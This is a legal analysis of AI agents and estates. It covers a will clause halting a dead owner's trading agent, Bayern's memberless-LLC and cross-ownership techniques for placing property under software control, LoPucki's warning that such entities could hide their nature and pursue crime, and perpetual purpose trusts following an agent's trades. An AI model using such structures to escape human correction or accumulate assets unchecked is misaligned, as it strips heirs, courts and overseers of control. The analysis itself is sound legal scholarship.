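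Stopping everything can also be a breach of duty. An executor who let the insurance on an empty house lapse might have to pay for fire damage, and one who left $1 million in bitcoin without deciding whether to keep it could face complaints if the price fell. If the dead person ran an unincorporated business, the Code lets the representative continue it for up to four months to preserve its value, and for longer with a court's approval. This rule might cover an AI agent that sells a service to regular customers, but it probably wouldn't cover one that only invests Ruth's savings.

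If the representative wants to use the agent while settling the estate, the safest course is to open a new account in the estate's name and write new instructions. These would tell the agent to prepare payments to creditors and heirs, and a person would approve each one. Once the estate has closed, an heir can start a copy of the agent under their own account, but the representative should first remove Ruth's private conversations, which might include questions about her health or complaints about the heir.

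### Whether an AI could be the executor

An AI agent could do much of an executor's paperwork, but it can't be the executor. The Uniform Law Commission defines a representative as an executor, an administrator or a "person" who does substantially the same job. As with powers of attorney, this definition excludes software. The Uniform Probate Code also requires a representative to file a written acceptance of the duties and to provide a bond if the court asks for one. The representative submits to the court's authority and can be liable for losses, rules that only work on someone who can pay money or obey a court order.

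A trust company can serve as executor in many states. It could use AI for almost all of the work, as long as the company took responsibility for any mistakes. A human executor could do the same on a smaller scale. Neither should rely on Ruth's own trading agent to review its trades, because the agent would be checking its own work.

Even if the law counted software as a person, the software would need its own money to compensate heirs for its mistakes, and the heirs would need a way to remove it. Whoever controlled the software could also control the estate. *Trust & Will CEO Bets Big on AI Agents, Warns of Misuse* (Burgess, 2026) quotes Cody Barbo, who runs an estate-planning company and supports AI agents, as worrying about "the predatory opportunities".

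### A clause for Ruth's will

Ruth can't rely on a will to stop her AI agent quickly, since weeks may pass before anyone reads it and a court confirms the executor. She should set a 30-day timer in the agent as well. She should also keep her passwords and bitcoin key out of the will, which generally becomes a public document once it reaches the court, and leave a sealed note that tells her executor where to find them. With those precautions in place, the will could include this clause, which a lawyer would need to adapt to her state's law:

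> I appoint my daughter as executor or, if she cannot serve, my nephew Daniel. No AI agent may serve as executor or choose one. All instructions I have given any AI agent end at my death, and my executor shall stop every AI agent from making new trades as soon as reasonably possible. My executor is not liable for profits lost because an AI agent stopped trading. For up to 90 days after appointment, my executor may use an AI agent to pay insurance, taxes and other costs needed to protect my property, if a person approves each payment. I consent to the disclosure to my executor of the contents of my electronic communications, including my conversations with AI agents, and of the agents' instructions, memories and records. My executor may use, copy and replace any device, password or key that controls my property, and may hire technical help at my estate's expense. My executor shall keep a full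 copy of each AI agent's records before deleting anything, and may then close the agent or give a copy of it, without my private conversations, to any beneficiary who wants one.

The order to stop means no one can argue that Ruth wanted her agent to go on saving for her heirs. It can't undo trades the broker made without notice of her death, which already bind her estate. The permission for essential payments keeps her insurance from lapsing by accident, and the 90-day limit prevents the temporary arrangement from becoming permanent.

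Her consent to disclosure gives companies the permission they need to release the contents of messages. If she has used a company's online tool, she should check that it names the same person, since the tool overrides the will. The power over keys lets her daughter move the bitcoin to a new wallet that the AI agent can't control. The money for experts pays for help with that, because a mistake with the key could lose the whole $1 million.

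The copy of the records that Ruth requires makes it possible to check every trade and prepare the tax returns. Removing her conversations protects her privacy if Daniel later wants the software. Naming a second executor means someone can take over if her daughter is ill or has died. The ban on AI executors would matter only if the law changed.

The last part removes the main reason an executor might hesitate to stop a profitable agent, which is the risk that an heir will complain the agent would have earned another $20,000. It does not protect an executor who leaves the agent running and loses money.

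## The argument that a company with no members could let software own property

Ruth's will covers only what she owned herself, and the last $1 million belongs to her limited liability company (LLC). If the company could continue without a human member and do whatever her AI agent decided, the agent would control the money almost as an owner does, although it can't own anything itself.

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) recounts an early version of this idea. In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a manufacturer, Personless Corporation, that buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would change little and that it could still enforce its contracts and property rights. Since 2014, Bayern has argued that anyone can use an LLC to build something similar under existing American law.

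### Bayern's four steps

An LLC suits this purpose because its founder can decide almost everything about how it works. The operating agreement, a private contract, sets how the company makes decisions and who makes them. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses this freedom in four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
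3. The founder transfers the software to the company, along with any equipment and intellectual property it needs.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves a memberless LLC: a company that has no owners and runs under its operating agreement.

The company, not the software, is the legal person, and the operating agreement makes the software's decisions count as the company's own. The software can be simple. For example, the company would lose a lawsuit by default if nobody responded, so the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend it.

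In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues give an example closer to Ruth's case. A wealthy founder wants to preserve a digital archive forever but doesn't trust future staff to run it, so the founder leaves both the money and the decisions to software.

Most steps in this argument are routine. Many LLCs have a single member, and an LLC can own software and equipment. One scholar has suggested that an agreement to follow software might be too vague for a court to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements. The main dispute is over whether the company can survive its founder's resignation.

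Section 701 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a model law for the states, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Dissolution starts the process of closing the company. Bayern reads the 90-day rule as a default, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't change it. The rule isn't on the act's list of those an agreement can't change, and the official comments describe the grounds for dissolution as defaults, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with a thousand years.

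New York gives companies 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) also relies on this wording.

The technique needs only one state whose law allows it, because American courts generally settle questions about a company's internal governance under the law of the state where it was formed. A founder who lives elsewhere could therefore form the company in that state.

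### Companies that own each other and agreements nobody can change

A court might still require every LLC to have a member. Bayern has two ways around this, and the neater one is cross-ownership. The founder creates two companies, gives each an operating agreement that defers to software, and makes each a member of the other. The founder then resigns from both, so each company still has a member but no human members.

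Corporate law limits this kind of arrangement by barring a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation it controls, because its directors could use those votes to stay in power. LLC statutes generally have no such rule. Neither company would need to vote anyway, since the software makes the decisions.

The alternative is to keep human members but make it practically impossible for them to change anything. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random, who each receive a small payment for joining. Overruling the software takes 990 votes, but the founder pays 20 members to promise to vote no on everything, so no proposal can get more than 980. Four friends could achieve much the same with an agreement that requires unanimous consent.

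Some statutes support this kind of agreement. Nevada's *NRS 86.286*, as published by Public.Law, lets an operating agreement require approval from someone outside the company for any amendment. An amendment made without that approval is void unless the agreement provides otherwise.

Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do, and under the uniform LLC act a member has to apply. If two companies run by software own each other, the only member that could apply to dissolve one is the other.

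### Scherer's objection and Bayern's reply

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes the fourth step, arguing that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. As Bayern quotes it, the argument starts from New York's definition of an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Scherer adds that states following the uniform LLC act describe every LLC as run by either members or managers, which assumes that it has members or managers.

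Scherer also appeals to what legislatures intended. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer calls a "legislative Freudian slip" that shows the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control. On this view, courts should reject companies without people as an absurd result, even if a literal reading allowed them.

Bayern answers that definitions don't override the working rules of a statute. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute has a rule for what happens when a company has no members. The uniform LLC act defines a member-managed company as any company that isn't manager-managed, so the label doesn't prove that members exist. Companies have also managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the words "him or her".

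Some statutes also expressly allow companies without members. Virginia lets an LLC begin without a member and sets no default deadline for finding one. Minnesota's 90-day period starts only after a first member joins. These rules exist mainly for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger than the opposing one, but the claim that a company can permanently have no members is harder to defend. A shelf company lacks members only until its first one joins. New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to continue the company and bring in a new member, so "such other period" most naturally means a longer or shorter time to do that. The Uniform Law Commission's current text also helps Bayern less than the 2006 version did, because under it an LLC forms only once at least one person has become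 a member. A judge could accept everything Bayern says about definitions and still hold that these laws allow a gap between members but not a plan never to have another member.

German lawyers have debated the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. According to Bayern and colleagues, some think it is illegal and others think it can last indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One argument against a permanent no-man company is that it would have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that this argument is weaker if software can make them.

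Bayern's stronger, practical reply to the charge of absurdity is that a court is unlikely to see the case until the company has done a lot of business. Suppose a robot buys a house for $350,000 through its company, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks what claim the neighbours would have and what the court should order. The seller has already received the money and has no obvious right to get the house back.

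This argument works well against neighbours who merely dislike living next to a robot, but less well against a founder's heirs or creditors, who might have a definite claim to the company's money. Their claims are also the most likely to reach a court after a death.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees with Bayern that the technique works and considers it a threat to humanity. A company would give software an identity it could use to trade, build up wealth and hide that it is software. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because software has no body to imprison, doesn't fear capture and can copy itself.

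That forecast is speculative. Criminals can already hide behind anonymous companies that have human owners, and a human criminal usually wants to keep the profits. Removing the owner helps only someone who wants the crime to continue and doesn't need the money.

LoPucki is more convincing on why states would struggle to stop such companies. States earn fees from the companies formed under their laws, so they compete to offer the rules that founders want. A founder can choose the least demanding state, and an existing company can move there quickly. If one state banned memberless companies, it would lose some fees, and the companies could carry on under another state's law.

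Most states also sell anonymous companies, according to LoPucki, so they can't tell which ones software controls. Bayern agrees that these companies would be hard to detect, because operating agreements are private and a founder could invent a member. Congress tried to reduce this secrecy in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's point still largely holds.

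The two disagree about what to do. Bayern would deal with fraud and other abuses directly, as the law does when people misuse ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive apartments. LoPucki thinks this comes too late if nobody can find out who, or what, is responsible. Ruth's case partly supports LoPucki, even though nobody in it is hiding anything. The state could keep listing her company as active for as long as someone paid its annual fees, without knowing that its only member was dead.

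### When the only member dies

The founder in Bayern's argument plans to leave and writes an operating agreement for that purpose. Ruth leaves only because she dies. Suppose her operating agreement doesn't mention death. Bayern used an example involving death to show that a company can end up with no members by accident. In that example, both parents in a family LLC die, and the agreement gives certain children 30 days to decide whether to become members. The company has no members until one of them does.

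The uniform LLC act has default rules for Ruth's situation:

- **Her membership** ends when she dies, and her family doesn't inherit her right to manage the company.
- **Her economic interest**, which is her right to receive money that the company pays out, passes to her estate. Her personal representative can also inspect the company's records in order to settle the estate.
- **A new member** can join within 90 days if the holders of most of the economic rights agree. Ruth held all of them, so her representative can decide alone.
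- **Dissolution** follows if nobody joins in time. The representative can then wind up the company, which means collecting what it is owed, paying its debts and distributing the rest.

In the running example, a court appoints the representative on day 40. This leaves 50 days to admit Ruth's daughter as a member, who could then give the AI agent new orders or switch it off. If the representative does nothing, the company dissolves on day 90 but continues to exist while someone winds it up. If the representative won't wind it up either, the heirs can appoint somebody else or ask a court to.

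Ruth's company owns the $1 million, and her estate is entitled to whatever the company pays out, so the company isn't ownerless in any practical sense. But it has nobody to run it until a new member joins.

#### The AI agent's authority in the meantime

During these weeks, the AI agent has a better legal claim to keep trading for the company than for Ruth's brokerage account. An agent's authority ends when its principal dies. Ruth was the principal for the brokerage account, but the principal here is the company, which still exists. A trade for the company on day 20 probably binds it even if the broker has read Ruth's obituary, just as a shop assistant can still sell goods the day after the shop's owner dies. A careful broker might freeze the company's account anyway, since nobody can confirm its instructions.

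Someone might argue that Ruth's order to reinvest everything is part of the operating agreement, since the uniform LLC act allows spoken and implied terms, including those of a sole member. But her order doesn't specify how long the company may go without members, so the 90-day default would still apply. After dissolution, the company may act only to wind up its affairs, so it couldn't keep reinvesting indefinitely.

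Her order to spend nothing could also close the company. The state can dissolve an LLC that doesn't pay its fees or file its annual report, and the operating agreement can't remove this power. An AI agent that took the order literally would refuse to pay the fee. Bayern's founder would need to make sure that the software kept paying it every year indefinitely.

#### If a court appoints a guardian

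Ruth's company could lose its only member while she is still alive. Under the uniform LLC act, a person stops being a member of a member-managed company when a court appoints a guardian or general conservator for them. If a court did this because of Ruth's dementia, the 90 days would begin. She would still own her economic interest, and whoever had authority over her property could use it to admit a new member. A guardian who didn't know the rule might miss the deadline and have to wind up a healthy business. Ruth can avoid this by naming a successor in the operating agreement.

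#### Nevada's different rule

Nevada law tries to prevent a company from being left without members. According to *In Nevada, LLC Membership May Survive The Grave*, a commentary on the state's law, a member's death doesn't by itself dissolve the company. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.491*, as published by FindLaw, a sole member's full status, including the right to manage, may pass to the heirs by will or by law. Ruth's daughter could therefore become a full member without anyone's consent, subject to the administration of the estate.

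The articles or the operating agreement can override this rule. Nevada also lets an agreement require an outsider's approval for amendments. An heir to the membership might therefore own the company but have little control over it, because she couldn't change the instruction to obey the software.

The table compares a founder who leaves on purpose with Ruth, whose operating agreement changes none of the default rules.

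| | Founder who follows Bayern's steps | Ruth under the uniform LLC act | Ruth in Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members afterwards | None | None until her estate admits one | Her heir |
| Right to the company's payouts | The founder, unless given up | Her estate, then her heirs | Her estate, then her heirs |
| Who can stop the AI agent from inside | Nobody | A new member, or whoever winds up the company | Her heir |
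| If nobody acts | Continues, if courts accept the agreement | Dissolves on day 90 | Continues |

### What a founder would need to add

Bayern's four steps also leave a gap under the uniform LLC act. A founder who resigns keeps the economic interest unless the agreement says otherwise, and it passes to the founder's heirs. Under the default rules, whoever holds that interest could admit a new member within the 90 days and take back control. A founder who wants nobody to own the company must therefore give up both the interest and the membership, and the operating agreement must rule out any new member.

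A will might do part of this. Bayern and colleagues note that a German company can lose its only member by inheriting its own shares. If Ruth left her economic interest to her company, no human would have a claim to its profits after her estate closed. Her creditors would still be paid first, and her representative could close the company before transferring anything. She could instead leave the interest to a purpose trust, which holds property for a purpose rather than for named people.

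Members' deaths also affect Bayern's alternatives. In the company with 1,000 members, if about 1% die each year and nobody replaces them, 990 remain after the first year. After one more death, the members can't reach the 990 votes needed to stop the software, even if they all want to. The four friends' company loses its last member when the last friend dies, which starts the 90-day period. Cross-ownership avoids the problem because companies have no natural lifespan, so it is the most durable of these designs.

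In Ruth's case, the more likely danger is that nobody asks a court to appoint a representative. The law would then treat her company as dissolved from day 90, but the AI agent could keep trading in the company's name, and a broker unaware of the dissolution might keep accepting the agent's orders.

### What courts and legislatures have done

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* cautions that cross-ownership would give AI systems these powers only if courts upheld it. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that legislatures can easily amend their LLC statutes to prevent such companies. A state could make the 90-day limit mandatory with one sentence, but to stop two companies from owning each other, it would also need to require a human somewhere in the chain of ownership.

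Idaho instead passed a general ban on AI personhood in 2022, as did North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. The law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the reasons behind the Idaho and Utah laws and criticizes the view that personhood depends on human genetics.

These bans may not affect Bayern's technique, because the legal person is the LLC, not the AI, and all three states recognize LLCs. A court could decide that the company is just a disguise for the software and apply the ban anyway, but the wording of the bans doesn't clearly require this.

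More recent proposals address property and management directly. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, discusses state legislatures that are considering whether AI can own property, sue or be sued. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and void any appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill comes closer to covering Bayern's technique, although a founder could argue that the software holds no office and that the company merely follows its operating agreement.

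According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, existing law requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets another legal person, such as a company, manage an LLC. An AI agent can't manage an LLC in its own name, but a company that follows an AI agent's decisions might be able to. The article proposes allowing AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations, because mistakes at large corporations can harm many more people.

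Other states have made it easier for software to run companies. A 2018 Vermont law lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". In 2021, Wyoming passed a law for decentralized autonomous organizations, which are groups that make decisions partly through programs on a blockchain. Under that law, an organization dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. An AI agent that trades every day could easily prevent this, so the rule would not dissolve a company whose owner has died and left software running.

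In many of these organizations, anyone who holds a digital token can vote. The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* says that software can hold tokens too, and discusses what would happen if AI systems held most of the votes. The organization might still have human members, but the AI systems would outvote them whenever the two groups disagreed.

The one-human rule in the proposal Cawley described would rule out a company that starts with no humans, but would not by itself cover a company like Ruth's, whose only human dies later. To cover that case, the law would also need to require a named successor, or set a deadline for finding one and bar the operating agreement from extending it.

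## Trusts that hold assets for a purpose and no human beneficiary

A company with no members depends on an untested reading of company law. Trusts are a much older way to separate property from any living owner, and several legislatures have expressly approved trusts with no human beneficiary. If Ruth puts $1 million into one and has the trustee follow her AI agent's investment decisions, the money could keep growing after her death even though nobody is allowed to spend it.

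In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee. The trustee becomes the legal owner but has to use the property for someone else, the beneficiary. If Ruth left $1 million in shares to a bank in trust for her daughter, the bank would own the shares and sign the sale orders, but the daughter would get the benefit. She could sue if the bank kept the money or lost it through carelessness. A purpose trust has an aim, such as preserving a collection of old cars, instead of a beneficiary, so there is no beneficiary who can sue the trustee.

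### Why English courts rejected most purpose trusts

In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1805), a woman had left property to the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The courts held that the trust failed because there must be somebody for whose benefit a court can order the trustee to carry out a trust. Charitable trusts, such as those for relieving poverty, satisfy this rule because the Attorney General can enforce them for the public. Benevolence and liberality covered much more than charity, so this trust was not charitable and nobody could enforce it.

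The courts applied the rule again in *Re Astor* (1952), which concerned a fund for good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. According to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, the trust was void because no one could enforce it and its purposes were too uncertain. Wilde (2022), in *Trusts of imperfect obligation*, quotes the judge's worry about large funds "which no court and no department of state can control". A fund that an AI agent keeps investing for decades after the owner dies would be a good example.

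In *Re Endacott* (1959), the Court of Appeal considered the will of Albert Endacott, who had left most of his property to his parish council to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The council argued that these words only explained his reason for the gift, so it could keep the money. The court held that he had tried to impose an obligation, but that his wording was too wide for it to be valid.

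English law allows a few exceptions, which Wilde lists as graves and monuments, particular animals and, probably, private religious ceremonies for souls. The painter J. M. W. Turner validly left money for a monument to himself in St Paul's Cathedral, and another man provided for his horses and hounds. Wilde thinks the best explanation is that ordinary people expect such gifts to work. Even in these cases, the trustee may decline to carry out the purpose, and the money then returns to the estate.

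An AI agent wouldn't decline to carry out the trust's purpose, and it has no reason to take the money for itself. But it could misread its instructions or make bad trades, so someone would still need the right to complain.

### Statutes that provide an enforcer

Modern statutes solve the problem by creating an enforcer, a person who can take the trustee to court although the money isn't for them. Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000. Section 408 allows a trust to care for animals that are alive during the settlor's lifetime, and ends it when the last one dies. Section 409 covers other noncharitable purposes. Vermont's version, Vermont Statutes Online's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, is current to the 2026 session and keeps the model's main rules:

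- **Enforcer.** The trust can name one. If it doesn't, a court can appoint one.
- **Duration.** Nobody can enforce the trust for more than 21 years.
- **Surplus.** If a court finds that the trust has more property than its purpose requires, the excess goes to the settlor or the settlor's successors, unless the trust directs it elsewhere.

States differ on what happens after 21 years. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* ends the trust and sets out who receives the property. The Iowa Trust Code's *Honorary trusts* forbids the trustee to carry out the trust beyond that point, even if its terms set a longer period.

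Delaware is more permissive. Section 3556 of its trust law, as published by CounselStack, upholds a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". It sets no time limit and gives the court no power to release a surplus while the trust continues. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 12 And Title 13* (2025) changed the section to let a trust give one person the exclusive right to enforce it. Ruth could therefore give Daniel that right and prevent her daughter from enforcing the trust. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains that enforcers can also agree to some changes without going to court.

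The Cayman Islands have allowed purpose trusts since 1997 under the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR). Under the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)*, only an enforcer can sue, so a person who benefits from the trust can sue only if they are also an enforcer. If the trust has no suitable enforcer, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits a crime and faces a $10,000 fine. Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) confirms that the 2021 revision now in force still requires an enforcer.

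STAR trusts can last indefinitely, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2025). Moore and Green's *Into Perpetuity* (2026) reports that the settlor of any new Cayman trust can now opt out of time limits when creating it.

### Which roles an AI agent could fill

An AI agent can't be the settlor because it has no property to give. It also can't create a valid trust on Ruth's behalf without her knowledge, since a trust requires a settlor who has mental capacity and intends to create it.

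An AI agent also cannot be the trustee, because a trustee has to own the property and so must be a legal person. For STAR trusts, Cayman law generally requires at least one trustee to be a trust corporation. Anyone who knowingly runs a STAR trust without one risks up to five years in prison.

The enforcer must be a person too. In Delaware, anyone who accepts the job submits to the authority of the state's courts. An AI agent could still help by reading the trustee's accounts every day and alerting the enforcer to anything odd. It should not be the same agent that chooses the investments.

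A trust could, however, exist to maintain the AI agent itself. Ruth could leave money to keep her agent running, much as a horse owner can leave money for feed. Section 408 wouldn't apply, because software isn't an animal, but section 409 might. A court could calculate the surplus from the cost of running the agent. If the agent costs $900 a month and the trust earns 5% a year, about $138,000 is enough for 21 years, and the court could release the other $862,000 to Ruth's heirs.

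### Trustees who follow an AI agent's directions

Under an ordinary trust, a bank can use AI to help it invest, but the bank remains responsible for the results. A directed trust divides the work between the trustee and someone else, often an investment adviser whose directions the trustee must follow. The D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023* says these trusts are becoming standard in sophisticated drafting. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, 18 states have adopted the model law on them.

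Under section 3313 of the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a trustee who follows an adviser's direction isn't liable for the resulting loss unless the trustee commits wilful misconduct. The Code defines this as intentional wrongdoing and expressly excludes recklessness. Unless the trust says otherwise, the trustee also has no duty to monitor the adviser or to warn anyone about a direction that seems foolish.

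The adviser has to be a "person", so Ruth can't appoint her AI agent. She could appoint an investment company that passes on whatever the agent decides. The company would normally owe the trust a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care, but Delaware lets the settlor remove that duty. If Ruth did so and the agent lost half the fund on one reckless trade, the bank could say it had followed directions and the company could say it owed no fiduciary duty, so Daniel might win nothing from either. In principle, the adviser could also be a memberless company that the AI agent runs, if courts accept such companies.

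Ruth could leave out the adviser and have the trust require the bank to buy whatever the software selects. Delaware gives settlors wide freedom over how trustees invest, and it protects a trustee who relies in good faith on the trust's express terms. But software isn't an adviser under section 3313, so that section wouldn't excuse the bank from monitoring. A cautious bank would probably insist on a human or corporate adviser, or refuse the job.

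The AI agent could also lose its control over investments. Courts can let trustees depart from investment terms in some circumstances, and the Uniform Trust Code allows a court to change administrative terms that are wasteful or impracticable. If the software broke down, a judge could replace it and leave the trust in place. Switching off the AI agent wouldn't end the trust either, because the bank could hire another manager and keep accumulating.

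### Whether "increase the fund" is a valid purpose

Written as the purpose of a trust, Ruth's accumulation mandate might read "to increase the fund".

The purpose is more certain than those in *Re Astor*, because comparing two account balances is easier than measuring good relations between nations. The wording doesn't specify how much risk to take or over what period to judge the result, but a court could apply the usual duty to invest prudently. Cayman law is especially lenient, since a court can reform an uncertain trust and may declare it void for uncertainty only if it can't establish the settlor's general intent.

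A court is more likely to call the purpose capricious. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trust's purpose must not be contrary to public policy, and frivolous or capricious purposes fail this test. In the English case *Brown v Burdett* (1882), a woman's will ordered her trustees to block up most of the rooms in her house for 20 years. The court refused to enforce the order, which would have kept a useful house empty and benefited nobody. A fund that may never spend anything is similar, although its investments give businesses capital.

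The purpose is also circular. Trustees normally invest to pay for something, such as a daughter's education or the care of a grave, but this trustee would invest to have more to invest. This makes the Code's surplus rule hard to apply, because a court has to decide how much money the purpose requires. The court could find that one dollar is enough, since a single dollar can grow, and treat the other $999,999 as surplus. It could also find that there is never any surplus, because every dollar helps the fund grow faster. The first reading seems better, because under the second the rule would never apply to the trusts most likely to collect more than anyone needs.

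Among US states, Delaware is the most likely to uphold a trust for this purpose. Growth is plainly possible, and section 3556 doesn't require the purpose to be sensible. A Delaware court could still refuse to uphold the trust on grounds of public policy, but the state's trust code calls for giving "maximum effect" to the settlor's freedom.

Ruth could avoid most of these problems by giving the trust a specific purpose, such as maintaining her greenhouse and its plants. If that cost $5,000 a year, $100,000 earning a 5% return would pay for it indefinitely. The trustee could reinvest some income for future repairs, a purpose that somebody could check by visiting the greenhouse. A court in a Uniform Trust Code state could release the remaining $900,000.

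### Purpose trusts with living enforcers

The best-known purpose trust that controls a business is probably the Patagonia Purpose Trust. In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave the trust all of the company's voting shares, 2% of the total. The trust exists to keep the company to its environmental values. The other 98% went to a nonprofit, which receives and spends the profits that the company doesn't reinvest. Members of the family and their advisers guide the trust, so living people can decide what its purpose requires when the business changes.

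Enforcers can sue a dishonest trustee, but they can also go to court when they are unsure what to do. According to JD Supra, the court in *AA v JTC*, a 2024 case about a Cayman purpose trust, held that an enforcer can ask it to approve a "momentous" decision, as a trustee can. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) reports another case from that year, *In re G Trust*, in which a trustee obtained the court's approval before starting a lawsuit and the judge discussed the enforcer's role.

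Some legislators want more human control over purpose trusts. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025) proposed a "virtuous trust" for business and other noncharitable purposes. A committee and the enforcers could change or end the trust if they all agreed to, for example because they thought it had accumulated enough. No trustee could serve as an enforcer or sit on the committee.

Most purpose trusts lack such a power. If all the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust are adults and agree, they can often end it and share the money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this, and its enforcer must make sure that the trustee carries out the purpose. If the purpose is to increase the fund, Daniel could sue the bank for spending money but not for saving too much.

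### Ruth's trust in years 1, 21 and 100

Suppose Ruth's will leaves $1 million to a bank in trust "to increase the fund", and the rest of her estate to her daughter. Daniel is the enforcer, and an investment company relays the AI agent's decisions. The fund grows by 4% a year after the bank's 1% fee. In the table, nobody has yet persuaded a court to strike down the purpose.

| | Who could stop it under the Uniform Trust Code | Who could stop it in Delaware |
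|---|---|---|
| Year 1 ($1 million) | The daughter, by proving that the purpose is invalid or the fund too large | The daughter, but only by proving that the purpose is invalid |
| Year 21 ($2.3 million) | The 21-year limit ends it | Probably nobody |
| Year 100 ($50 million) | It ended 79 years earlier | A court, if the purpose has become unlawful or no longer exists |

In year 1, the daughter has a strong reason to go to court, because she would receive the money if the trust failed. Delaware's exclusive right of enforcement probably wouldn't stop her, since arguing that a trust is invalid is different from enforcing it. If Ruth had created the trust during her lifetime, Delaware law would have let her change its purpose until her death, with the consent of Daniel and the bank.

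In year 21, under Illinois law, the money would be distributed according to any directions in the trust. If there were none, the money would go to whoever was entitled to the rest of Ruth's estate, in this case her daughter or her daughter's heirs. Ruth might try to get around the limit by directing the money into a second purpose trust for another 21 years, but a court could well treat the two as one trust.

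A Delaware court would have little room to intervene in a 100-year-old accumulation trust. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts* (2023) lets a court change a trust's purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful or the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose. An accumulation trust always has a purpose, because its fund can always grow. The legislature could still change the law.

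Daniel would be long dead by then. The Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware trusts, can appoint a new enforcer, but only if someone asks. Unless the trust says otherwise, anyone with an interest in its purpose beyond that of the general public may ask. In a trust that only accumulates money, this may mean the bank and the companies that run the AI agent, all of which earn fees for as long as the trust lasts. The bank's fee alone would be about $500,000 a year. The Cayman rule that a trustee must report a missing enforcer within 30 days is better, but the $10,000 fine is about one week of the bank's fee.

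## How states reclaim unclaimed and ownerless property

Unclaimed property law would not stop a trust like this one, because the bank is the fund's legal owner and knows where it is. By contrast, if Ruth dies and her family never comes forward, her broker will hold $1 million for someone it can't reach. States have a procedure for taking over such accounts, but it depends on the owner being inactive, and Ruth's AI agent logs in every day.

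### Three ways property reaches the state

Lawyers often use "escheat" for any transfer of ownerless or unclaimed property to the state, but the term covers several procedures, and heirs are much more likely to recover property under some than under others.

The oldest procedure applies when someone dies without a will or heirs. After the Norman Conquest, all land in England belonged to the Crown, which took back a tenant's land if the tenant died without an heir. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016), a model law for the states, this rule later spread to money and goods, and the state now becomes their outright owner. States differ on how distant an heir can be. Tennessee stops at the descendants of the dead person's grandparents, so a first cousin can inherit but a second cousin can't. Ruth has a daughter, so no state can take her estate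 this way.

Unclaimed property law applies when the owner or the owner's heirs have lost contact with a company that holds their property. The state takes custody of the property but not ownership, so Ruth's daughter could still claim the money decades later. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that states couldn't take custody of unclaimed US savings bonds, because the US Treasury was already holding the money for the owners. But the Treasury does pay a state that has become the bonds' legal owner through escheat.

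The third procedure deals with dissolved companies. In England, under the Companies Act 2006, anything a company still owns when it dissolves passes to the Crown immediately as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. Former members generally have six years to apply to restore the company and recover the property or its value. In the United States, a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds it up, and its creditors and members have priority over the state. Under the uniform act, if a dissolving company owes money to someone who doesn't collect it, the state can take custody of the money after one year.

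If Ruth's company were English and her AI agent, under orders to spend nothing, refused to pay for the company's annual filing, the registrar could strike the company off. The company's money would then belong to the Crown, and the agent would be trading with it. In the United States, if nobody wound the company up, its broker would be holding an unclaimed account, much like the one in Ruth's name.

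### From the broker to the state

The procedure for an unclaimed account has five steps:

1. **A holder has the property.** This is a person or company, such as a bank or broker, with a duty to keep property for its owner or pay it over.
2. **A dormancy period passes without contact from the owner.** The general period in the uniform acts fell from seven years to five in 1981 and to three in 1995.
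3. **The holder warns the owner** that the state is about to take the property.
4. **The holder reports the property and transfers it** to a state official, often the treasurer or controller.
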